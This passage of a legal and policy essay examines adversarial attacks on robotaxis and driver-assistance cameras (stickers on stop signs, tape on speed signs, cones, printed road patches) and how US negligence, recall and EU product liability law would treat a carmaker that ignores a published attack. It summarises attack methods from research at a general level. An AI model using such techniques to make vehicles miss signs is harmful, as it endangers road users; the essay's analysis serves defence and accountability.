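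The attackers in these cases relied on the rule that a robotaxi must not push past people in its way. The rule is hard to change because a car that pushes past an attacker might run over a bystander. A company that relaxes it for emergencies has to trust its software to recognise an emergency.

The longest series of incidents was in Denver, where Waymo opened its service in September 2026. A man in a Toyota stopped in front of its cars, put cones around them and threw eggs at them about 30 times. Waymo had photographs and video of him and reported seven of the incidents to the police. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that prosecutors first called it a civil matter because the eggs had done no lasting damage, but later began collecting evidence of damage. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports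 that Waymo disagreed about the damage because it had to take the cars out of service and pay for cleaning.

Cones could still trap a Waymo more than three years after the San Francisco protest. The Denver car was surrounded by cones, though, which justifies staying still much more than a cone on the bonnet does. The Denver case also suggests that a company cannot count on cameras and the threat of prosecution to deter people.

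### The search for a harmful patch

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared research on attacks against machine learning with what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, for incidents caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as patches, designed to make a model err. They told a conference in February 2023 that they had found none.

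That search is almost four years old, from when robotaxis ran in only a few cities, so it cannot rule out later incidents. The 2025 and 2026 news reports of attacks on robotaxis describe blocking, vandalism and arson. They cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and a patch could be much harder to notice than a fire.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. It reports that attacks on AI had mostly occurred in research, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep learning systems. The participants expected such attacks to become more frequent, especially where criminals could make money or a state could gain a strategic advantage. These motives apply more to attacks on baggage screening and medical billing than to attacks on stop signs.

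### Why a patch could go unrecognised

Suppose a car with driver assistance misses a stop sign that has stickers on it and hits another car. The police will probably find a driver who failed to stop and a sign that looks vandalised. An engineer may later find the missed detection in the car's data, but it could be explained as an ordinary error, because detectors also miss some unaltered signs, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out.

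Musser and colleagues also note that it is often unclear whether something counts as an attack on an AI system or as ordinary behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera. They add that an attack that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. If the company updates its software before investigators test the sign, they could therefore wrongly conclude that the stickers had nothing to do with the crash.

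An investigator would therefore need the camera recording, the software version that was running and, ideally, the sign itself. The investigator could rerun the model on the recording with the stickers edited out, and then with plain stickers of the same size in the same places. If the model misses the sign only with the original stickers, their pattern caused the error. A robotaxi company can do this itself if it keeps its recordings, but footage from a private car may no longer exist.

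A simple calculation shows how much the absence of known cases can prove. If there have been *N* patch attacks, and each had an independent chance *r* of somebody recognising and reporting it, the probability of having no known case is:

$$P(\text{no known case}) = (1-r)^N$$

If each patch attack had a 10% chance of being recognised, there would be a 35% chance of no known case after ten attacks, but only a 0.5% chance after 50. If each had a 1% chance, there would still be a 37% chance of no known case after 100 attacks. Nobody has measured the recognition rate, and it probably depends on the attacker. Protesters want publicity, and one of Safe Street Rebel's posts had about 4.6 million views. Someone who wants to cause a crash and get away with it will keep quiet. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that protesters do not use patches, but much weaker evidence that more dangerous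 attackers do not.

### The case for a low priority

An attacker with an easier way to cause the same harm has no reason to compute a patch. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that knocking over a stop sign defeats every model, from any angle and in any light, whereas a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and may not work on a particular car. The low rates at which patches transfer to production cars strengthen this argument.

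Apruzzese and colleagues found much the same preference among criminals who set up fake websites to steal passwords. A security company gave them about 9,000 such pages from July 2022 that its deep learning detector had been uncertain about. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks familiar for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get such pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 attempts, relied only on their knowledge of the field.

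The sample of 9,000 pages would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about. The researchers wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Later papers sometimes repeat their finding without adding to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, cites them for the lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

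Criminals online can also use trial and error more easily than someone on a street. They can put up thousands of pages and keep the ones that get through, but a person who tries hundreds of stickers on a stop sign will attract attention. An attacker on the road therefore has more reason to compute a pattern or test it in private, though pulling down the sign is still easier than either.

Companies also argue that a patch would have to fool more than a camera. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), Mobileye says it combines several AI models with fixed safety rules. In one of its examples, the system decides whether to brake by a majority vote of camera, radar and lidar. This should help when a patch hides a truck, but it helps less with a stop sign because radar cannot read one. Protection then depends on the map and on detecting cross traffic in time.

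Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defenders should prioritise the most likely threats and consider everything an attack requires, including the attacker's time and skill. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A carmaker that follows this advice would not buy an expensive patch defence first, but it would have no excuse for ignoring attacks as simple as a strip of tape.

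### What a patch offers an attacker

The usual reply is that a patch can fool machines and leave human drivers unaffected, whereas a bag over a stop sign endangers everyone. DiffSign provides some evidence for this: its posters put a false sign on real cars' displays in almost every run, but most people surveyed did not think a DiffSign picture contained the real sign. Someone hostile to robotaxis might want an attack that selective. Safe Street Rebel said its "enemies are cars, not people in cars". But a cone on a bonnet is just as selective and costs nothing. A patch becomes useful when the attacker wants the car to do something other than stop, such as drive through a junction, and that would endanger the people the protesters tried to spare.

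One sticker design might also work on a whole fleet, since cars with the same software should make the same mistakes. The stickers that hid a stop sign from one car in the car park tests would presumably hide it from other cars of that model. However, Wang and colleagues tested only one car of each model, and a software update could stop the attack from working. The evidence for cones is broader, because they stopped cars from two companies that had developed their software separately.

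A subtle patch may also stay in place longer than an obvious one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* acknowledges that an attacker could gain time and deniability this way, but offers no data. The survey about the dirty road patch provides indirect support, since few people said they would take control in time. Any estimate of how long a patched sign would go unfixed, compared with a fallen one, is still a guess.

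The skill an attacker needs is probably falling. Wang's team had to rebuild published attacks without the original code, which would have stopped most amateurs in 2024. AI coding tools can now do much of that work, and the CHAI experiments used a language model to generate text for the signs. Copying McAfee's tape attack took no skill once the company had published where to put the tape. Finding out which pattern works on a particular car is still difficult and requires access to one.

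### The missing stop sign near Tampa

Human drivers also depend on signs that anyone can remove. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove into a rural junction near Tampa, Florida, and an eight-ton truck hit their car, killing all three. The stop sign was lying face-down beside the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997).

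Prosecutors charged three people aged 19 and 20 who admitted stealing about 20 other road signs. They denied touching this one, and the prosecution had no fingerprints or eyewitnesses to place them there. A jury convicted them of manslaughter in 1997, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison. In *Cole v. State* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed one defendant's manslaughter convictions because of the prosecutor's closing remarks in an "extremely close case". The National Registry of Exonerations reports that the court also reversed the other two defendants' convictions and that prosecutors then dropped the manslaughter charges. Nobody established what brought the sign down, though one witness had seen a truck reversing towards it the day before the crash and found it on the ground when he came back.

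At least 11 people testified that they noticed the fallen sign in the day before the crash but did not report it. Others later said it had been down for several days. Even an obvious hazard can go unreported, so a patch's subtlety is less of an advantage than it seems. Fallen signs are also common. A county engineer estimated that vandals, thieves and collisions eventually damage or remove a quarter of the area's road signs.

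A current map would have shown the junction whether the sign had fallen over, disappeared or had stickers on it. Checking the map protects against all of these, so a carmaker can justify it by fallen signs alone, without estimating how likely a patch attack is. That estimate matters much more for a defence that works only against patches and makes the camera less accurate. In American negligence cases, courts weigh the likelihood of harm, among other things, against the burden of a precaution.

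The prosecutors charged the alleged thieves, not the county. In the United States, a road authority usually has to repair a stop sign within a reasonable time once it knows the sign is down, although rules on government immunity vary by state. Anyone who drives past a fallen sign can report it, but a road crew may mistake an adversarial patch for graffiti on a legible sign and leave it for later. The authority needs to hear from someone who knows that cars are failing to detect the sign. A robotaxi company whose cars repeatedly fail to detect a stop sign that is on their map may be the only one with that information.

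## United States law on a known but unused attack

American courts do not appear to have decided a case about an adversarial patch, which is unsurprising because nobody has identified a crash caused by one. The closest cases involve a hacked Jeep, stolen Kias, and a Tesla that drove through an intersection while its driver reached for his phone.

Federal vehicle safety law lets a regulator order a recall before anyone gets hurt, while state law mainly compensates people after an injury. Under both, much depends on what the manufacturer knew.

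### Official warnings about altered signs

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, advises manufacturers in *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) to consider how someone might manipulate what a vehicle's sensors detect. Recommendation G.6 lists "road sign modification", citing McAfee's tape experiment, and false positives in machine learning, citing Keen Lab's tests on a Tesla. Under G.7, manufacturers should design out unreasonable risks to safety-critical systems or reduce them to an acceptable level, and where possible remove any function whose risk is both unavoidable and unnecessary. Under G.8, they should add layers of protection against any remaining risks.

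G.7 fits the tape case well, because Tesla could probably have cut the link between the sign reading and the cruise control.

NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance treats the altered sign as a cybersecurity risk, which makes it harder for a supplier to repeat Mobileye's argument that the tape was not an attack. But the guidance is voluntary, and NHTSA declined, in the 2022 notice issuing it, to define "state of the art" or to suggest how carmakers and suppliers should divide their responsibilities. The guidance matters more in a lawsuit, where an injured person could use it as evidence that the manufacturer had been warned and that a reasonable company would have investigated.

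In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, issued a more general warning. Its note VU#425163 describes a weakness in neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, whereas its notes usually describe flaws in particular products. CERT/CC gives Keen Lab's lane stickers as an example and advises developers to test their models against known attacks, train them on attacked examples and add other protections.

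In a lawsuit, the injured person could cite this note's advice on testing, and the manufacturer could respond that CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, notified no vendors and listed a severity score of zero. The score means little because CERT/CC left blank the fields used to calculate it. The lack of a solution is a better defence, but only against a claim that the company should have eliminated the weakness, and it does not excuse a company that never tested for the weakness. That defence has also weakened since 2020, because researchers have reported that adversarial training stops some sign attacks almost completely.

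### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015, *Wired* magazine described how two security researchers had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. They could affect its brakes, steering and throttle. Fiat Chrysler (FCA) had released a software update five days before the article. The day after the article, the phone network blocked the connection the researchers had used, and a day later FCA announced a recall. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company reported that the recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles.

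NHTSA (2015) then opened an inquiry into the recall. The agency had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file, only the researchers' demonstration. By the time it closed the inquiry, it had reviewed 30 complaints and field reports, 26 of them submitted after the article. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) records no confirmed hack among them.

The recall is the best American precedent for acting on a known attack before anyone uses it to do harm. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, said the recall "sets an important precedent" for how the agency and the industry would respond to such vulnerabilities (Carrier Management, 2015).

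FCA's recall is a precedent for good practice more than for law, because the company recalled the cars voluntarily. FCA told NHTSA that it had not determined that a defect existed. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, does state that FCA "has decided that a defect" exists, but federal rules prescribe that sentence for recall letters, so it is weak evidence that the company changed its mind. NHTSA never ruled on whether there was a defect. When it closed the inquiry, it noted only that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

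FCA did not act especially quickly either. Senator Edward Markey complained in *Senator Markey Statement on Fiat Chrysler Recall* (2015) that the company had known about the weakness for nearly nine months.

FCA reported that the Jeep hack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. A carmaker today could make the same points about a computed road patch, but FCA recalled its cars despite them. But the hack could directly control a moving car from far away, and one update removed the weakness, whereas a patch affects only cars that pass it, and no update is known to stop every patch. The case for a recall is therefore strongest when a simple software change would prevent the dangerous behaviour, as it probably would have with McAfee's tape.

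NHTSA does not always support a recall, even when criminals are already exploiting a weakness. From 2022, videos on social media showed how to steal certain Kias and Hyundais that lacked an engine immobiliser, using little more than a USB plug. Eighteen state attorneys general asked for a recall, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls for national recall of theft-prone Hyundai/Kia vehicles* (2023) linked the thefts to deaths. NHTSA replied that the case did not meet its criteria, according to NOLN's *NHTSA Won't Recall Theft-Prone Kias and Hyundais* (2023), although a hacking demonstration without victims had led to a recall. One possible reason for the difference is that a thief has to steal the car before endangering anyone with it, whereas the hackers interfered with a car that its owner was driving, as a patch would.

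### When a vulnerability is a defect

NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It published a draft bulletin on applying this rule to new technology in April 2016 (NHTSA, 2016) and issued the final version that September (NHTSA, 2016). Under the final version, a vulnerability in automated safety technology is a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. When engineers know the cause of a software hazard, the agency does not need a record of failures to find a defect.

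The harder part is "unreasonable risk", which normally requires that the defect be likely to contribute to more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. But if the hazard is serious enough, an "exceedingly small" number can suffice. The agency takes that phrase from a 1977 court decision about carburettors that caught fire. A defect that makes a driver lose control can count as safety-related no matter how few crashes it is likely to cause. A patch that makes a car steer out of its lane could plausibly fall into that category, but one that only puts a wrong number on a display would not.

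The draft listed five factors for judging a cybersecurity vulnerability, including one that nobody had yet exploited. NHTSA left them out of the final bulletin, saying that it would deal with cybersecurity later, but that the law on defects still applied to it. The factors are still a useful way to compare two of the attacks described earlier:

| Factor | Tape on a speed sign | Dirty road patch |
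|---|---|---|
| Time since discovery | Public since February 2020 | Public since 2020 |
| Expertise needed | None, once published | Expert |
| Public knowledge of the system | Position of the tape is public | Openpilot's code is public; Tesla's is not |
| Window of opportunity | Any moment when nobody is watching the sign | About a minute on an empty road |
| Equipment | Two inches of tape | Over 100 square metres of printed sheets |

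By these factors, the tape is a more urgent problem than the road patch, even though the road patch would do more harm if it worked. A company that ranks attacks by technical sophistication would wrongly put the road patch first, because it is the more impressive research.

The draft also included a sentence limiting defects to failures attributable to the vehicle and not to the driver or the road conditions. A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign is a road condition. The final bulletin omits the sentence, but the argument remains available because the sentence rested on a court decision. The argument isn't very convincing, because the camera is meant to read signs in whatever state they are in, just as a tyre is meant to grip a wet road.

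Tesla's reply to Keen Lab, that a driver can easily override Autopilot, is a weaker defense. According to the final bulletin, a system that lets the driver give up control may itself pose an unreasonable risk if it does not adequately account for a distracted driver who has to take over. This is the agency's opinion and has no force of law, but the agency decides whether to open an investigation.

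### Owners who sue before anyone is hurt

Car owners have tried to sue over hacking risks that had not harmed them. In federal court they need standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), buyers argued that carmakers had sold them vehicles that hackers could take over. The buyers knew of no car hacked outside a controlled setting, and the judges called the risk speculative. The judges also rejected the buyers' claim that they had paid too much, because the buyers had not pointed to recalls, falling resale prices or money they had spent on replacements.

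Owners of the recalled FCA vehicles could point to a real demonstration, but they also lost. Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022) summarises the ruling of the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeal court. By that stage of the case, the owners had to prove that they had overpaid, but they offered only allegations. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022) also stresses the lack of evidence. An economist's estimate of how much less buyers would have paid might have changed the result.

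Some courts are less strict. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tapply v. Whirlpool Corp*, the Sixth Circuit in August 2025 allowed buyers to sue over an alleged defect that had caused no harm, on the theory that they had not received what they paid for. An owner whose car misreads a taped sign might therefore have a better chance of being allowed to sue in some parts of the country than in others.

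These cases decide who may sue and provide almost no guidance on how a carmaker should treat a known attack. *Cahen* is also not binding precedent. A company would be wrong to treat these cases as permission to ignore an adversarial patch, because someone injured in a crash can easily show a concrete injury.

### An invented crash

Suppose a carmaker sells a driver assistance system that stops for stop signs. Researchers publish a paper on stickers that hide a stop sign from several detectors, and send it to the company. The company files the paper without testing the stickers. Two years later, somebody puts them on a sign at a rural junction. One of the company's cars drives through at 45 mph while its driver is looking at a phone, and kills a motorcyclist.

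The motorcyclist's family could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the carmaker owed the motorcyclist a duty of care, that it acted less carefully than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the death. They could also claim that the car had a design defect. In many states, the court would apply a risk-utility test, weighing the design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The family would usually need to show a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product. In some states, the court would also, or instead, consider whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

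A published patch defence may be a poor choice of alternative design. The company could reply that researchers had tested it only on research models, that it was too slow for a moving car or that it made the camera miss ordinary signs more often. A check against a map is a better choice, particularly if other carmakers already use one. The family could also propose a system that slows down at any junction it cannot interpret, though the company would answer that needless braking causes crashes too.

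Causation may be the hardest part of the family's case. They would need the recording and other evidence described earlier to show that the stickers, and not glare or distance, hid the sign from the car. They would also have to show that a precaution would have saved the motorcyclist. Proving that the company failed to test the stickers would not be enough by itself, because the company might have tested them, found that they worked and still had no practical way to respond.

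### Burden against probability and loss

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

For a fleet of cars, it is easier to count expected crashes. Let *N*ₐ be the number of patch crashes expected over the life of the fleet, *N*ₒ the number of crashes expected from signs that the camera misses for ordinary reasons such as mud, branches or a fallen post, and *r* the share of both that the precaution prevents. The precaution is then worth its cost if:

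$$B < r\,(N_a + N_o)\,L$$

The figures in this example are invented. The carmaker can choose between a filter and a map check, each of which costs $12 million over ten years. The filter works only against patches, so *N*ₒ does not count towards its benefit. The map check works whatever the reason for the missed sign. Each prevents 80% of the crashes it targets, and the average crash causes a $10 million loss. The company expects two ordinary missed-sign crashes in ten years.

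| Patch crashes expected in ten years | Loss prevented by the filter | Loss prevented by the map check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $16 million |
| 0.1 | $0.8 million | $16.8 million |
| 1.5 | $12 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $24 million | $40 million |

The filter is worth its cost only if the company expects more than 1.5 crashes caused by patch attacks, and nobody knows how many to expect. A jury could reasonably find for the carmaker if the filter were the only alternative design offered.

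The map check is worth its cost even if nobody ever uses a patch. Its value depends on the number of ordinary missed-sign crashes, which the company can estimate from its own records. If that number were 0.5 instead of two, the map check would prevent only $4 million in losses if there were no attacks, and whether it was worth its cost would depend on the unknown attack rate.

Testing is much cheaper than either precaution. If a track test of the published stickers cost $200,000, it would be justified by a 1-in-50 chance of leading the company to prevent one such crash, not counting the cost of the fix. The hypothetical carmaker's greatest legal risk therefore comes from its decision to file the paper unread, provided the family can show that a test would have led to a change.

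Courts do not expect juries to do this arithmetic, and many courts describe reasonable care without mentioning the formula. It is mainly useful for identifying which facts the two sides will argue about.

### When the attacker's crime breaks the chain

The carmaker would argue that the person with the stickers killed the motorcyclist. In the United States, there is generally no duty to protect others from a stranger's crime. Even where there is a duty, an unforeseeable crime can be a superseding cause, which makes the criminal alone liable.

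The thefts of Kia and Hyundai cars have become an important test of these rules. Cities sued the companies for the cost of dealing with stolen cars. In their *Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Governmental Entities Complaint*, Kia and Hyundai argued that neither the thieves' acts nor a social media craze was foreseeable, and that the cars complied with federal anti-theft rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce goes further in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America* (2024), arguing that a company has no duty to guard against crime merely because the crime is foreseeable. Otherwise, it argues, the makers of almost any product that criminals misuse might have to pay.

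The district court let the negligence claims proceed because it considered the thefts a foreseeable result of leaving out anti-theft devices, as ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Seeks New York Court of Appeals' Guidance* explains. In June 2025, the Ninth Circuit (2025) agreed with the district court on the claims under Ohio law. It relied on a case in which Cincinnati sued gun manufacturers. The manufacturers argued that they had no duty to protect the city from criminals because they had no special relationship with it. Ohio's highest court rejected this argument because the city was complaining about the manufacturers' own carelessness.

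New York law was less clear, so in the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), the judges asked New York's highest court whether the companies owed the state's cities a duty of care. One of the three judges dissented. NACo's *City of Buffalo et al. v. Kia/Hyundai*, from an association of American counties, calls the June decisions a significant victory for local governments, but the decisions only allowed the case to continue, and no court had yet found that the companies were careless.

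The motorcyclist's family would find it easier than the cities to establish a duty of care. Manufacturers ordinarily owe this duty to people their products physically injure, including bystanders, whereas a city's claim to recover policing costs is unusual.

The family's position on foreseeability is weaker in one respect, because thieves had stolen thousands of cars, whereas nobody is known to have caused a crash with a patch. But the company had at least received a description of this exact attack. Courts also usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every detail. It is very foreseeable that a car will drive through a junction because its camera missed the sign, whether the cause is mud, theft of the sign or a sticker. If the map check that the company left out would have prevented all three, the attacker's crime is a weaker excuse.

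The answer will vary by state, unlike under the stricter European rule on third parties.

### A distracted driver and Tesla's share

The driver in the invented crash was looking at a phone, and the carmaker would also blame the driver. A Miami jury considered a similar argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction with a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, and that his foot on the accelerator had overridden the system.

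In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

The Key Largo case shows that a driver's obvious carelessness does not necessarily clear the manufacturer, although a jury's verdict does not bind other courts and nobody had tampered with the stop sign. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, which cost the company far more than the $12 million precautions in the example above.

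In a patch case, the attacker would also be to blame, but states differ on whether a jury may assign part of the fault to someone who acted deliberately. Where it may not, the attacker's crime does not reduce the carmaker's percentage, unless the crime was a superseding cause. If the car were a robotaxi, there would be no driver to bear the other 67% of the fault.

### Tricking, hacking and the standard of care

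Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* whether American law on hacking covers someone who fools a machine without breaking into it. Three of the five researchers had worked on the stop-sign stickers. In one hypothetical case, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, and a competitor's car misses one and injures someone. They could not say whether this would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmitted harmful information to the car's computer. The founder could answer that he had bypassed no security and that the car had simply looked at a sign.

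A broad reading of the Act might criminalize people who wear make-up to avoid face recognition and researchers who test cars. Under a narrow reading, in which tricking a machine is not hacking, companies may think that their duty to secure products does not cover such tricks. Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate and address tricking is as irresponsible as poor security in general. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against companies with inadequate security, could treat weak resistance to known attacks as an unfair practice without calling the attacks hacking.

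This view is right that it doesn't matter whether McAfee's tape counted as an attack. The comparison with ordinary security is less helpful for deciding what a company has to do, because a software company can usually fix a vulnerability with an update, whereas a carmaker may only be able to make an attack harder.

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) considered who would be liable if an adversarial example caused a consumer drone to do damage. They found that courts had no industry standard for judging whether a system had been developed carefully. Makers of ordinary software had generally escaped product liability for attacks on it, though that might change if an attack caused physical injuries. If a drone company adapts a free model from a university and runs it on a rented cloud service, it may also be hard to tell whose part failed. They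 asked researchers to publish comparable tests of attacks and defences, and developers to build systems that keep enough records for an investigation.

Since then, ISO/SAE 21434 and the other standards described earlier have partly closed the gap, and NHTSA has named altered signs as a risk. A court could now find a company careless for having no process for dealing with published attacks, which would have been difficult in 2018. But the court would still have no set threshold for judging the result of that process. If a company tested the stickers, found that they worked one time in ten and accepted the risk for stated reasons, neither the company nor a judge could look up whether that was good enough.

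Records have improved less. When someone asked NHTSA to cover forensic data retrieval in its 2022 guidance, the agency agreed that the subject was important but ruled it out of scope.

Carmakers cannot rely on the absence of a firm standard or on their competitors' inaction. In 1932, Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for two barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried such radios at the time. Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

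### Rules for cars without drivers

Federal regulation of automated driving rests largely on NHTSA's power over defects. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required manufacturers of automated vehicles to have a written cybersecurity plan, but the Senate did not pass it. An order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance, but not published attacks that have not caused a crash. A manufacturer that decides it has a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to avoid calling a problem a defect.

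States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorisation before they operate driverless vehicles commercially. California's 2018 rules for deploying such vehicles are more relevant to patches. They required a manufacturer to certify that its vehicle could detect and respond to cyber-attacks and to "false or spurious messages", in line with the industry's best practices. It is unclear whether a sticker on a stop sign counts as a false message. Calo and colleagues could not answer the same question for federal hacking law, and a manufacturer could sign the certificate in good faith without having considered the question.

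A newer California law may matter more. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a vehicle breaks a traffic law while driving itself. If a robotaxi runs a stop sign with stickers on it, the officer can issue the notice without knowing what the stickers are for. The company then has an official record that its car missed that sign, and if a second car misses it a week later, the company will find it very hard to argue that it had no warning.

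## European law when a third party exploits a weakness

New European Union rules on liability for injuries caused by defective products take effect on 9 December 2026. Under them, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by blaming a criminal who exploited the defect. A manufacturer sued in the United States can still make that argument, and in some states it might win.

The injured person first has to show that the product was defective, and no court appears to have decided whether a car is defective if it misses a stop sign with stickers on it. Other European rules apply before anyone gets hurt. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, but most of it does not apply to cars.

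### Which cars and countries the new rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules. An older car might come under the new rules if a software update, such as one that lets it drive without supervision, changes it enough to legally count as a new product.

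All 27 member states have to pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished by late summer. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted 13 states, including France and Spain, that had reported no significant progress. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

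If a state is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. The court applies the old national law and interprets it as closely to the directive as the wording of that law allows.

### Whether the car is defective

Suppose the hypothetical crash from the discussion of American law happens in Germany in 2029, and the car was first sold in 2027. In that crash, the car missed a stop sign altered with stickers in a published attack pattern and killed a motorcyclist.

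The motorcyclist's family would have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the carmaker was careless. The American test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the likelihood of harm, is therefore not formally part of the case.

Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. The directive's recitals explain its articles but are not binding. According to recital 30, the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular victim expected.

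The family would argue that people often put stickers on road signs and that human drivers still stop at those signs. The carmaker would answer that its system only assists a driver, that the manual warns of missed signs and that no camera on the market reads every damaged sign. Under recital 31, however, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use can include a user's lack of concentration. Tesla's override argument would therefore be weaker here, though the driver's role still affects what the public may expect. The family's case would be much stronger if the car were a robotaxi with no driver.

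A product can also be defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability. The family could argue this, but they do not need to show that stickers count as a cyberattack, because the car is defective if the public is entitled to expect it to stop at a legible sign with stickers on it.

The research paper alone would not prove this. As the car park tests showed, an attack's success against a research model is weak evidence of how a particular car would respond. The family would need evidence about the car that crashed or another of the same model. Recital 30 helps them a little, because a court may treat a car as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Under Article 7(3), a court could not find the car defective solely because a competitor's system is better.

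The expected level of safety is the hardest issue to predict. The claimant has a strong case if a sticker hides the sign from every passing car until it is too late to brake, especially if a map check would have stopped the car. The case is much weaker if the pattern works only at one angle in bright sun.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The directive mainly makes manufacturers liable, and Article 4 defines them broadly. A company is a manufacturer if it makes a product, has somebody else make it, puts its own name on it, or develops it for its own use. A robotaxi company that builds its own driving system can therefore be liable even if it never sells a car. A company that buys finished cars and adds its own system would probably also count, because Article 8 extends liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it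 into service.

An operator that only buys and runs another company's robotaxis is a deployer in the sense used so far, but not a manufacturer. The injured person would have to sue it under other national rules, for example for carelessly ignoring a warning. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

Similarly, a hospital is not the manufacturer of an image classifier it buys, but it probably is if it develops one for its own patients. Public funding does not necessarily change this, because recital 26 treats products made for a publicly funded service as part of a commercial activity.

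A supplier is also liable if its defective component makes the whole product defective, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company. But under Article 11, the supplier is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains its component. Mobileye could have used this defence in the tape case because Tesla decided to let the cruise control act on the camera's reading, but Tesla would have had no equivalent defence against the victim.

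European product liability law excludes free software developed outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, so a drone maker cannot shift liability to the university that published the vision model it uses.

### Evidence and presumptions

The family would have the stickers and perhaps a police report, while the carmaker would have the camera recordings, the software and its record of what it did with the research paper. Under Article 9, once the family has made a plausible case, the court must order the carmaker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. Reed Smith warns that in many member states disclosure could include communications with a company's in-house lawyers, so an internal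 memo advising engineers not to test the stickers might end up in court.

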